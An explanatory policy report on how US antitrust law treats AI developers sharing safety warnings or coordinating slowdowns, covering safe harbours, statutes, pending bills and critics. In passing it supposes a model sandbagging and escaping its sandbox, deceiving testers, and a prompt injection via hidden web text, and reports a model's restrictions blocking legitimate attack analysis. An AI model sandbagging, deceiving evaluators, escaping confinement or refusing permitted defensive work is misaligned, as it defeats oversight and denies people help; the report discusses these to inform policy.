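Companies can use the agencies' 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information immediately, without applying. The statement stayed in place when the general guidelines were withdrawn. It covers technical information such as the signature of a malicious program, the internet address an attack comes from, or a way to block it. The agencies distinguished this from information about prices, output or business plans.

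The statement fits AI safety poorly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told the agencies that the statement does not adequately cover flaws in AI models, such as tricks for getting past their safeguards or corrupted training data. In the example there may be no attacker, since the model itself is defeating the test. The developers' lawyers could argue that such a technical warning is as harmless to competition as the information the statement covers, but they would be relying on an analogy.

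New guidance on AI could close that gap, but it would not bind states or private plaintiffs. Mondaq adds that if a state or private plaintiff sues, a court may still find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. A developer could therefore cite the guidance in court, but it would still have to pay for its defence.

### A contract for joint research

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* gives stronger protection because it binds the courts. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when supporters argued that the threat of antitrust litigation was holding back American technology. In 1993 Congress extended it to joint production. The Act defines joint ventures broadly, to include experiments, testing, and collecting, exchanging and analysing research information. Courts may not condemn such a venture under the per se rule, whether the claim arises under federal law or a similar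 state law.

Partners can also limit the damages they would have to pay if they lose a lawsuit. To do so, they must tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the venture is for within 90 days of signing their agreement. A successful plaintiff then recovers only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. The agencies do not have to approve the venture, but one of them publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The limit on damages takes effect when the notice appears, which should happen within 30 days.

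Replacing triple damages with single damages could be enough to change a cautious lawyer's advice. In the invented example of a safety call worth $400,000 to a company, the lawyer feared a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $50 million. If $45 million of that is triple damages and the rest is legal fees and executives' time, single damages would cut the cost of the suit to $20 million. The expected cost of making the call would then fall from $500,000 to $200,000, which is less than the call is worth, so the company would make it. A statement from the agencies would leave triple damages in place, so it would have the same effect only if it brought the chance of a lawsuit below 0.8 per cent.

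The act protects people "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture, so it does not cover an informal phone call between engineers. The three developers could sign a short research contract on Tuesday. This would guarantee them the rule of reason, which a court would probably have applied anyway. They would not get the limit on damages, because no notice could be published in time. Just Security argues that formal contracts often don't suit such fast-moving research. That is a good objection to drafting a contract during an emergency, but the developers could sign one months earlier. If they had already notified the agencies of a standing venture to study deceptive models, it would cover Monday's warning.

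The act's definition of a joint venture excludes exchanging cost, sales or price information that the project doesn't reasonably require, dividing a market between the partners, and restricting how a partner markets or supplies its products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that the act gives pacing agreements only partial protection. The developers could study a deceptive model together, but the act wouldn't protect a promise to keep it off the market.

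Since 2004 the act has also covered organisations that develop standards. Courts judge these organisations under the rule of reason, and the organisations can limit the damages they owe, but the companies that take part in their work do not share this protection. If developers set up a joint body for AI safety standards, the body could therefore be better protected than its members.

### The cybersecurity exemption

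The *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* of 2015 goes further than the agencies' statement of the year before by exempting certain exchanges from antitrust law. Private companies may give one another "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", or help one another deal with a cybersecurity threat, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes. They need no contract, notice or approval. The exemption covers claims by the government and by private plaintiffs, including claims under state antitrust laws. The act does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans.

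The exemption is in force, but only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2025 and has lapsed twice since then, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). After the second lapse, Congress renewed it and backdated the renewal to the original expiry date. The president signed the renewal on 3 February 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The backdating helped companies that had kept sharing information during the lapses, but a lawyer advising a company during a lapse could not have known that Congress would backdate the renewal.

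Another stopgap law then moved the expiry date to December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has voted to extend the act through 2035 as part of its annual defence bill, and that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision. The defence bill had stalled in the Senate. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has also held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech.

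Some work on AI already depends on the exemption. The Treasury Department runs a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which companies and government agencies use to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Industry groups told House leaders in July that another lapse would put the programme at risk.

Whether the exemption covers the three developers depends on what their models do. If a model hides its abilities during a test and then breaks out of the computer system that confines it, the developers can reasonably call this a cybersecurity threat and share the details at once. A model that only gives wrong answers about biology does not threaten the security of any computer system. Nor is it defeating a security measure, because the act defines such measures as ways of protecting computer systems and their data, and a biology test protects neither.

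### When the government only encourages companies

Government encouragement does not make an agreement between rivals lawful. The Supreme Court settled this in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). During the Great Depression, small refiners in the Midwest had more petrol than they could store, and they were selling it so cheaply that prices were falling everywhere. In 1935 and 1936 the major oil companies organised themselves to buy the surplus. They told the courts that federal officials, who wanted prices to recover, had known of the buying and supported it.

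The Supreme Court upheld their criminal convictions. It said the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the buying programmes "or tacitly approved them". A 1933 recovery law set out how an industry could obtain immunity through formal approval, and the oil companies had not followed that procedure. The Court reasoned that if informal approval were enough, individual officials would be deciding national policy in place of Congress.

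President Trump's signature on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the participating companies no more antitrust protection than the officials' approval gave the oil companies. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, and no statute lets the president suspend antitrust law by signing such a document.

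The companies have little need for legal protection to carry out the accord. Each can appoint an auditor and set up a committee without limiting what it or anyone else sells. They would be at risk if they made further arrangements in the belief that the accord authorised them. For example, they might all choose the same auditor and agree to stop training whenever it found a serious problem at any one of them. If they were sued over that agreement, they could not use the accord as a defence.

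The accord could still help companies defend themselves on the facts. If several tighten their controls in the same month, each can say it was responding to the president rather than to its rivals.

### Voluntary agreements for national defence

The president can protect cooperation between competitors under section 708 of the *Defense Production Act*, a law from the Korean War. The section lets him consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence, a term that includes the protection of critical infrastructure. Companies that carry out such an agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims under federal and state law. Felstead mentions that the section deserves further study.

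The procedure has several steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
2. Government officials hold and chair meetings with the companies to write the agreement. They announce each meeting in the *Federal Register* at least seven days in advance and keep a full transcript.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, certifies in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose.
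4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the government supervises how the companies carry it out.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of masks, medicines and other supplies coordinate. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. The seven days' notice alone would make the procedure too slow for the three AI developers, but they could exchange their test records immediately if an agreement were already in place. No such agreement appears to exist for AI safety.

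Section 708 is the existing law best suited to a joint slowdown, because it has no general exclusion for limits on output. The government would have to find a threat to national defence and explain why a milder arrangement would not be enough. If challenged in court, the companies would have to prove that they had stayed within the agreement. If the government wanted to grant the waiver that Amodei requested, it could start with Section 708 without waiting for Congress.

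The table applies each instrument to the warning about deceptive models.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves open | Time needed | Use for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 guidelines | Joint work below 20% of the market, or with three rival research efforts | Suits by states and private plaintiffs | None while they were in force | None since December 2024 |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | A specific plan that companies describe | Suits by states and private plaintiffs, and a change of mind by the agency | Often months | Only if the companies asked in advance |
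| 2014 statement | Technical information about cyberthreats | Suits by states and private plaintiffs | None | A helpful analogy |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and production under a contract | Suits under the rule of reason, for single damages after notice | Up to 30 days after notification for the damages limit | Good if the companies signed and notified in advance |
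| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Cyberthreats and defences against them | Suits over anything else the companies share | None | Only if the deception threatens a computer system |
| White House accord | Internal controls, auditors and board committees | All antitrust claims | None | None |
| Section 708 | Agreements for national defence that the government approves | Suits over conduct outside the agreement | Probably months | Strong if an agreement already exists |

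If the three developers have prepared nothing, they have to rely mainly on ordinary antitrust law and take the same precautions as with any other safety warning. If all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, they can also send the warning through its channel. Membership gives them no immunity, but it lets them use rules that their lawyers have already approved.

### Proposals for new guidance

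Researchers proposed an antitrust safe harbour for AI safety before the agencies withdrew their guidelines. Duus (2024), in *Safety Haven*, recommended one for joint safety research and credited an earlier version to Luke Muehlhauser. She was more pessimistic about the law than Felstead, and thought that many well-meant collaborations would run into trouble with antitrust regulators. The 2026 inquiry brought more detailed proposals, which differ mainly in whether they protect small groups of companies or particular kinds of work.

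ICLE wants the agencies to restore the 20 per cent zone and add a 25 per cent zone for research and development. It argues that joint research deserves a higher limit because rivals and customers also benefit from a company's discoveries, so companies working alone do too little research. The European Union's research exemption of 2023 uses the same 25 per cent limit. ICLE would also copy its two-year grace period. If two partners began with 24 per cent of a market and grew to 28 per cent because their research succeeded, they would stay protected for two more years.

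This would help two small AI companies that want to build a safety test together. It would not cover three leading developers, although their models are the most likely to need such a test. ICLE's other proposals might help them more. ICLE asks for separate safe harbours for sharing training data and for sharing information about cyberthreats. It also wants the agencies to confirm that open, non-discriminatory work on safety standards falls under the rule of reason.

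The Competitive Enterprise Institute asks for a safe harbour that covers both AI security (whether someone can compromise a system) and AI safety (whether the system behaves as intended). Its examples of safety problems include false statements and models whose behaviour drifts over time. A model that deceives its testers would clearly count as well. The proposal sets no market-share limit, so leading developers could use it, but the institute leaves the exact conditions to the agencies and their technical advisers.

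Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, also starts from the type of work. He is a former general counsel of the FTC and wrote for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He proposes four safe harbours:

- research, testing and development before a product reaches the market;
- joint projects to build data centres and supply them with power;
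- technical standards, including common safety tests and ways for different systems to work together;
- information that companies need to compare tools for privacy, security or moving data between services.

Companies would lose this protection if they made a bare agreement on prices, output, wages or customers, exchanged sensitive information that the project did not need, or shut rivals out without a technical or financial reason. The three developers could describe their exchange as joint testing under the first heading. The fourth heading would fit less well, because Abbott wrote it for comparing tools and not for urgent warnings. But he says elsewhere that the agencies should allow companies to cooperate on technical safeguards against dangerous uses of AI.

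Felstead would combine new guidance with legislation. The agencies could create a safe harbour for safety research, or at least state that they will judge it under the rule of reason. Congress could amend the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* to also cover a pause in development. Developers would have to limit the pause's length, link it to a specific danger such as a newly found vulnerability, and agree on it through an open process that others could review. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity act.

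### A bill that would cover the warning

An exemption of this kind is now before Congress. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. According to the summary in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), current law protects the sharing of information about cyberthreats but has no equivalent for AI threats. House members introduced a matching bill the same day. It went to the Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed no further action by late August.

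The bill would protect exchanges of information and assistance about six kinds of risk. They include theft or copying of a model by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; help with weapons of mass destruction; serious damage to critical infrastructure; and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. Another is AI that substantially reduces people's ability to evaluate or control it, including through "deceptive" or "evasive" activity. A model that gives false answers to hide dangerous knowledge from its testers fits this description well.

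The three developers could therefore exchange their records by Wednesday without a contract or any notice to the government. They would have to act in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with the risk, though the bill's definition of exclusive purpose allows an "insubstantial part" for other purposes. Each company that received information would also need reasonable internal controls on its use, such as giving the records to its safety team but not to the engineers who plan its next product. The exchange could not include prices or costs. Unlike the 2015 cybersecurity act, the bill does not separately forbid exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans, so the limit on purpose would have to keep those out.

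The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the developers would have to prove that they met its conditions. A customer could still sue, and the companies would still have to pay lawyers. Suppose the company in the invented example expects to spend $5 million on the case and has a one-in-five chance of failing to prove its defence and paying $45 million in damages. A lawsuit would then cost it $14 million on average. With a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost of the call falls to $140,000. The company would make the call, even though it would still face some legal risk under the bill.

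The protection in these proposals has widened with each draft. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute's version covered only information and assistance concerning the risks of frontier models. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta offered the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would also have let companies exchange information to coordinate strategies for delay. The July bill would let developers agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce one of the listed risks.

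If the three developers decided on Wednesday to postpone their releases until they had a reliable test, they would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the danger and the planned restriction. The bill sets no waiting period and does not require the department's approval, so the delay could begin the same day. The notice would stay confidential, which would protect details of the flaw but keep customers from learning why a product is late.

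The attorney general could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the delay was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. A delay might increase those risks if three careful developers held back a tool that hospitals and power companies needed to defend themselves against cyberattacks. The bill does not let the department object merely because the delay costs customers too much.

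## Would an antitrust exemption protect safety or the largest companies?

An exemption for exchanging safety warnings would do little to strengthen the largest AI companies. If it also let them agree on how fast to improve their models, it could protect their lead over smaller rivals, especially if new regulation held those rivals back. Several officials, competitors and commentators opposed the waiver Amodei asked for in September 2026, but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

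### How a joint slowdown could freeze a lead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together earn nearly 90 per cent of AI revenue, according to Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026). The figure comes from an opinion column hostile to the three companies, but if it is roughly right, an agreement between them would cover most of the market.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability scale and a challenger's scores 80. The leader gains 20 points a year and the challenger gains 30, so the challenger catches up after two years. If a limit holds both to 10 points a year, the gap stays at 20 for as long as the limit lasts.

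A fixed ceiling, by contrast, would let the challenger catch up. If nobody may go above 110 until researchers have better safety tests, the leader reaches 110 in six months and the challenger reaches it in a year. The objection is therefore much stronger against a speed limit than against a ceiling. In practice the two are hard to separate because no agreed scale exists. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A company that chose the measure could pick one that left its own models room to grow.

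The leading companies would also save money on training. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that they could do so without fearing that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them.

Shared safety standards could keep out newcomers even if nobody agreed to slow down. In *İnsanlık namına yavaşlıyormuş gibi yapmak*, Recep Gündüz, a Turkish competition-law adviser, warns that a release threshold written by three companies that spend billions on training becomes a barrier to new entrants, because the firms that write a rule are usually those that can follow it most cheaply. A test that costs $20 million per model is trivial for a company with $40 billion in revenue, but it would use up 40 per cent of the funds of a startup that had raised $50 million.

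Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the models on their own computers. These developers cannot comply with a standard that requires them to monitor users or withdraw a model that proves dangerous, because they do not control the copies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that developers of closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* reports that the two companies have also raised alarms there about Chinese open models in particular.

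Losing open models could also make some people less safe. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's Claude, the model's restrictions on cybersecurity questions got in the way, and the company turned to GLM, an open Chinese model. A standard that removed open models would have taken away a tool the victims needed. The American Conservative treats this as evidence against Anthropic's whole approach, but it better supports giving defenders special access, which a closed developer can also provide.

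The large companies also have financial ties to one another. In *The "Safety" Cartel*, aicentral notes that Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A company that profits from a rival's success has less reason to compete hard against it, even if the two have no agreement.

### Dangerous or merely unnecessary?

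Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, considers an exemption dangerous. Speaking for himself rather than the agency, he said the companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", The Indian Express reported. He compared combining regulation with an exemption to digging a moat.

That combination matters because a cartel with strong competitors outside it usually fails. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down by private agreement, Meta or a Chinese developer could overtake them and win their customers. Regulation that also slowed the outsiders would remove this danger, so the agreement could last much longer and its members would have more influence over the common pace.

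Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected that the rules for such an important technology cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies and has its own interest in the outcome, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and other small technology companies.

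Other critics call an exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the same years, called for enforcing existing laws, which she argued already cover dangerous or defective products and apply to AI companies like everyone else.

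Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, is more accommodating. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the administration was considering whether to extend the 2014 statement on cyberthreats to AI, but that Woodward said on 17 September that no leading developer had asked him for a meeting. This makes it harder to believe that antitrust law was an urgent obstacle at the time. By early October, however, companies were asking for the broad exemption that Koenig reported.

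David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, replied to Amodei that a company that wants to slow down can do so without anyone's permission. He is right about the law, but he leaves out what the company could lose by slowing down. In July, Axios described a growing belief among AI leaders that no developer could risk slowing down alone. Gündüz answers that competition is supposed to work this way. Customers benefit because no company can risk falling behind, and a joint slowdown would remove that pressure.

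Critics who call an exemption dangerous and critics who call it unnecessary are mostly talking about different conduct. An exemption would change little for technical warnings but a great deal for agreements on the pace of AI development, and the danger to competition comes from those agreements. Kanter can therefore consistently accept ordinary safety cooperation and oppose an exemption that might shelter a cartel. But the fact that companies are already allowed to share warnings does not address the concern that AI is being developed too fast.

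### What antitrust experts told the Chamber

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It asked whether the law should treat this as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

The Chamber offered two possible answers. One is that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can distinguish narrow, genuine safety cooperation from a bare restraint on competition. The other is that agreements to cooperate on safety carry an obvious legal risk whatever their motive, so an exemption or guidance would help.

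Most of the experts rejected an exemption, but they proposed different alternatives. One wanted binding regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. Another accepted that fear of the law might discourage some useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting organisation could work on safety without new legislation. An expert who favoured guidance warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, and thought explicit coordination without either an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

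One expert chose the second answer and gave the most detailed criticism of the first. The expert argued that letting companies suppress competition as far as safety requires would invite agencies and courts to weigh harm to competition against other social benefits, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. Companies could then ask for the same treatment for any other popular cause. The expert wanted only guidance, not a statute, because agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes.

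The canvass is a useful collection of arguments but weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, though it says the members come from across the political spectrum. The Chamber published seven answers without names and did not say how many people had replied. The second option also combined an exemption with guidance, though most of the panel wanted to keep the two separate.

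### Does slowing down cost the leaders anything?

Defenders of the companies can reply that a leader who slows down gives up revenue too. A company that slows down alone does lose revenue, since its customers can go to a faster rival. If all the main rivals slow down together, customers have few other places to go, and every company saves money on training. The leaders would still lose some new business, because a less capable model attracts fewer users.

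Amodei's critics find the timing suspicious because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he is not worried enough to delay the sale. OpenAI postponed its share sale to the following year, citing safety, though The American Conservative suspects that growing losses were part of the reason. Anthropic's decision to proceed and OpenAI's decision to delay are both weak evidence of the companies' motives.

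A share sale does not necessarily make a company want a slowdown. Investors in a fast-growing company pay mainly for future profits, and Karpf notes that Anthropic has spoken of a potential market of $30 trillion. Suppose investors think a developer has an even chance of staying among the leaders, and that it will be worth $2 trillion if it does and nothing otherwise. They would then value it at $1 trillion. If they discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, a slowdown that delays all those profits by a year would reduce the company's value by about $91 billion.

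But if the slowdown also raises the company's chance of staying among the leaders from 50 to 60 per cent, the expected value rises to $1.2 trillion. That is worth about $1.09 trillion after the year's delay, so the company gains about $91 billion overall. The slowdown therefore costs the leaders money if challengers remain free to catch up, but can be profitable if the agreement keeps challengers behind.

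A company's share-sale documents could help outsiders judge which of these it expects, because American law requires it to tell investors about material risks to its business. If Anthropic listed coordinated pacing as a threat to growth in its prospectus, that would support its claim to be making a sacrifice. If Anthropic instead told investors that pacing would reduce spending or make new competitors less likely, regulators would have reason to doubt the safety argument.

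### Harm that customers do not pay for

A better argument for the companies is that ordinary competition does not protect people outside the market, who would be most of the victims of a disaster. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock count risks to national security and democratic stability among such externalities.

This is a good reason for somebody to restrain the companies, but not necessarily for letting them decide the restraint themselves. A cartel of cement makers would also reduce pollution, because it would sell less cement. But its members would choose the output that earned them the most money, which would be the best level for the public only by luck. Developers who agreed on a pace would be similarly tempted to choose one that suited their finances.

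Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, thinks existing law can make companies pay for the harm. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that the threat of lawsuits stops companies every day from building dangerous products, partly because investors will not fund a product with high liability. She adds that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that collusion would weaken liability. She does not explain in detail how, but it could happen because courts often judge whether a developer was careless by comparing it with others in the industry. If all the leading developers have agreed on the same safety measures, the victim cannot point to a more careful company.

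Liability works less well for very large disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $5 trillion in damage can pay at most a fifth of it before going bankrupt. Its shareholders lose only what they invested, so they have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, even if courts work perfectly and victims can prove what caused the damage. Teachout accepts that existing law is not enough, and wants stronger rights for private plaintiffs and whistleblowers as well as new safety laws.

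### Public rules, and the years before they exist

Many critics want the government to set binding rules so that companies do not need private agreements. Karpf compares the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan with the supervisors who work inside large banks. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who stay only as long as a company allows would be more like the auditors of Enron, the American energy company whose accounts proved fraudulent in 2001.

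Other critics are as suspicious of public rules as they are of private ones. Townhall and The American Conservative both expect licensing, mandatory testing and approved auditors to drive out startups that cannot afford the lawyers. For them, regulation is the main danger and the antitrust exemption makes it worse. The leading companies do try to shape public rules to their advantage, for example by lobbying for government reviews to cover lagging rivals. But a legislature at least has to answer to people outside the industry. It can exempt small companies, hear from open-weight developers and change a rule that proves harmful. The companies affected can also challenge the rule in court.

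In September 2026 Congress was still discussing such rules. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards from developers of advanced models and give the federal government a role in testing those models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed a separate federal framework. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI supported both efforts and that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Even after Congress passes a law, an agency has to hire experts and write the tests, which could take years.

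In the meantime, developers have no legally safe way to promise one another a longer delay. If Amodei's forecast of a major attack by AI agents within 6 to 12 months is right, a statute that takes two years to write and apply would come too late.

A broad exemption would carry its own risks during those years. Customers who build their businesses around the leaders' models may be slow to switch later, so a lead that an agreement preserved for two years could outlast the agreement. Companies could also cite their agreement as proof that Congress need not act. These risks are small for an exemption that covers only technical warnings. The Banks–Schiff bill, which Bloomberg's source said lawmakers had added to the annual defence bill, would protect exchanges of such warnings. It would also protect joint delays, and that protection needs much closer supervision.

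### Rules for the meetings

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but they would keep safety talks going and look for a way to structure them until the government takes the lead. This framing is sensible because rivals can hold useful meetings without the power to set a common pace.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meet every month to compare how their models have helped hackers. Competition lawyers would worry about what else the companies might discuss and whom they might leave out. An official in the room could stop an engineer who began to talk about a launch date. That would make an agreement during the meeting less likely, but the companies could still reach one by phone afterwards. An unlawful agreement would also remain unlawful even if the official did not object to it.

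The official would also need enough expertise to recognise when a technical proposal gave one company an advantage. Karpf doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent, because he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A government official does not depend on the company for a fee, but may still hope to work there. Banning officials from joining a member company for a year or two after they leave the post would reduce this problem.

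Published minutes would help companies that were not at the meeting. A startup could learn that the members were planning a common test, and could object before customers began to demand it. The minutes could not describe a flaw that hackers might still exploit, so the government would have to keep a full record and release some of it later.

Too much openness can also help a cartel. The American Conservative reports that American railways once lobbied for laws requiring them to publish their rates, because published rates showed which railways were secretly giving discounts. Minutes listing how much computing power each developer planned to use would similarly help members check that nobody was breaking an unwritten pact. The minutes should therefore list who attended, the subjects discussed and any standard proposed, but not each company's plans.

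Open membership would reduce the risk that the largest companies keep useful information to themselves. aicentral gives the example of Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in important software. Members could use Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic did not offer to the public. The model could also help attackers, which was a reason to restrict it, but companies outside the group went without a useful tool. Safety talks could admit any developer that meets published requirements for protecting secrets. A small company might still lack the staff to attend. If every developer joined, an illegal agreement between them would face no outside competitors, so open membership needs limits on what members may discuss.

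A ban on exchanging prices and release plans would do the most to prevent ordinary collusion. Mondaq similarly advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and keep making their own decisions. But the ban would also prevent companies from agreeing on a slowdown, since they cannot coordinate their releases without discussing them. If the government thought a joint delay was necessary, an official could hear each company's plans separately and set the delay under some legal authority, so the companies would not need to negotiate with one another.

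An expiry date would stop a temporary permission from becoming permanent by neglect. To get it renewed, the companies would have to show Congress what the talks had achieved, and smaller rivals could describe any harm. But lawyers may halt useful exchanges as the date approaches, as the lapses in the cybersecurity act show. Congress could limit this by guaranteeing that anything the companies shared before the expiry date would stay protected.

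Even with these rules, the members could design a safety test around their own products. An official may not notice, and a startup that reads the minutes may not have the money to develop a better test. If an independent body chose the test and the pass mark, and had to consider what compliance would cost a small developer, the largest companies would have much less power to use a safety standard to keep competitors out.

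## Why regulate narrow AI and general AI differently?

Safety rules written for the largest AI developers can be too expensive for small ones. Regulators could limit that harm by applying the strictest rules only to general-purpose systems. The case for giving the developers of those systems extra duties is good, but the case for relaxing the rules on narrow tools, some of which already influence who gets a job or a loan, is much weaker.

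### Uses that nobody can list in advance

A government can regulate AI by use, leaving airline AI to airline regulators and medical AI to medical regulators. According to the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, NVIDIA and IBM have suggested this approach. The group thinks this approach made sense when almost every system could do only one kind of job. It argues that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 bring three new problems: people can misuse them in many fields, they improve unusually fast, and they might escape human control. It wants a central regulator that sets stricter requirements for more capable models.

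The European Union ran into this difficulty with its AI Act. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), written while lawmakers were still negotiating the text, traces the problem to product-safety law, which sets requirements for a product based on its intended purpose. For example, a company that makes synthetic fabric for reinforcing soil has to meet one standard if the fabric will go under a road and another if it will go into a dam. The first draft of the Act, from 2021, took the same approach to AI, classifying a system as high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed purpose, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit.

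Boine and Rolnick explain why neither the provider of a general model nor its customer could have complied with the law. The provider had to use training data suited to the people the system would affect, but did not know who those people would be. The customer did know, but was often a school, a court or an emergency service without the training data or money to adapt the model. Boine and Rolnick expected that few customers would be able to comply, that some would ignore the law, and that others would avoid general models for high-risk work.

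A list of high-risk uses also fails to cover harm from other uses. ChatGPT invented a story that an American radio host had embezzled money from a charity, and answering general questions was not on the list. The final Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

This is a strong argument against lists, but not against every rule based on use. A law against defamation or discrimination in lending applies whatever software the offender used. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general model, but unlike the Center for AI Policy, they conclude that most rules should address applications and their consequences. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and correct computer code, and these uses share little except the model's technical properties,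 such as its size, which reveal little about the harm each use might do.

### One flaw, many products

A flaw in a general model can affect every product built on it. Suppose that hidden text on a web page can make a model reveal a user's private messages, and that 200 companies have built products on the model. If each company spends $50,000 on a filter, they spend $10 million in total, and some filters will probably fail. The developer might be able to repair the model once for $1 million. A rule that applies only to the 200 companies would not require the developer to make this cheaper and more reliable repair.

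Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists several tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities and making the model harder to manipulate. He thinks rules based on how AI is used can easily become burdensome and are not enough for the most advanced systems, though he does not oppose them. He would place the extra duties on the company as a whole because its models change almost weekly.

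Wang and colleagues explain that a narrow system is easier to test because it has a defined task. Evaluators can test a program that finds tumours by comparing its answers with known diagnoses for scans that its developer kept out of training, and other evaluators can repeat the test. Tests of a general model's reasoning or knowledge of language are a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job, partly because customers change its behaviour through further training and instructions. A hospital would therefore have to test an assistant built on a general model for use with its own patients, even if the developer had examined the model thoroughly.

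### Where the worst dangers lie

John Gibson, chief commercial officer of the British AI company Faculty, proposes speeding up narrow AI and being cautious about general AI. He argued for this in a speech that Faculty published as *Artificial Intelligence*. Faculty's website dates the speech to November 2019, which must be wrong because Gibson discusses ChatGPT. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Can Artificial Intelligence be regulated and if so how?* (2024) lists him as a speaker at its debate on 28 February 2024.

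Gibson described a graph with a system's capability on one axis and its generality on the other, and drew a line around the corner where both are high. He argued that regulators should help companies adopt the systems outside that corner and be careful with those inside it. He thinks governments should take any chance of AGI seriously, and he could imagine them restricting access to AGI as they restrict the ingredients of biological and nuclear weapons.

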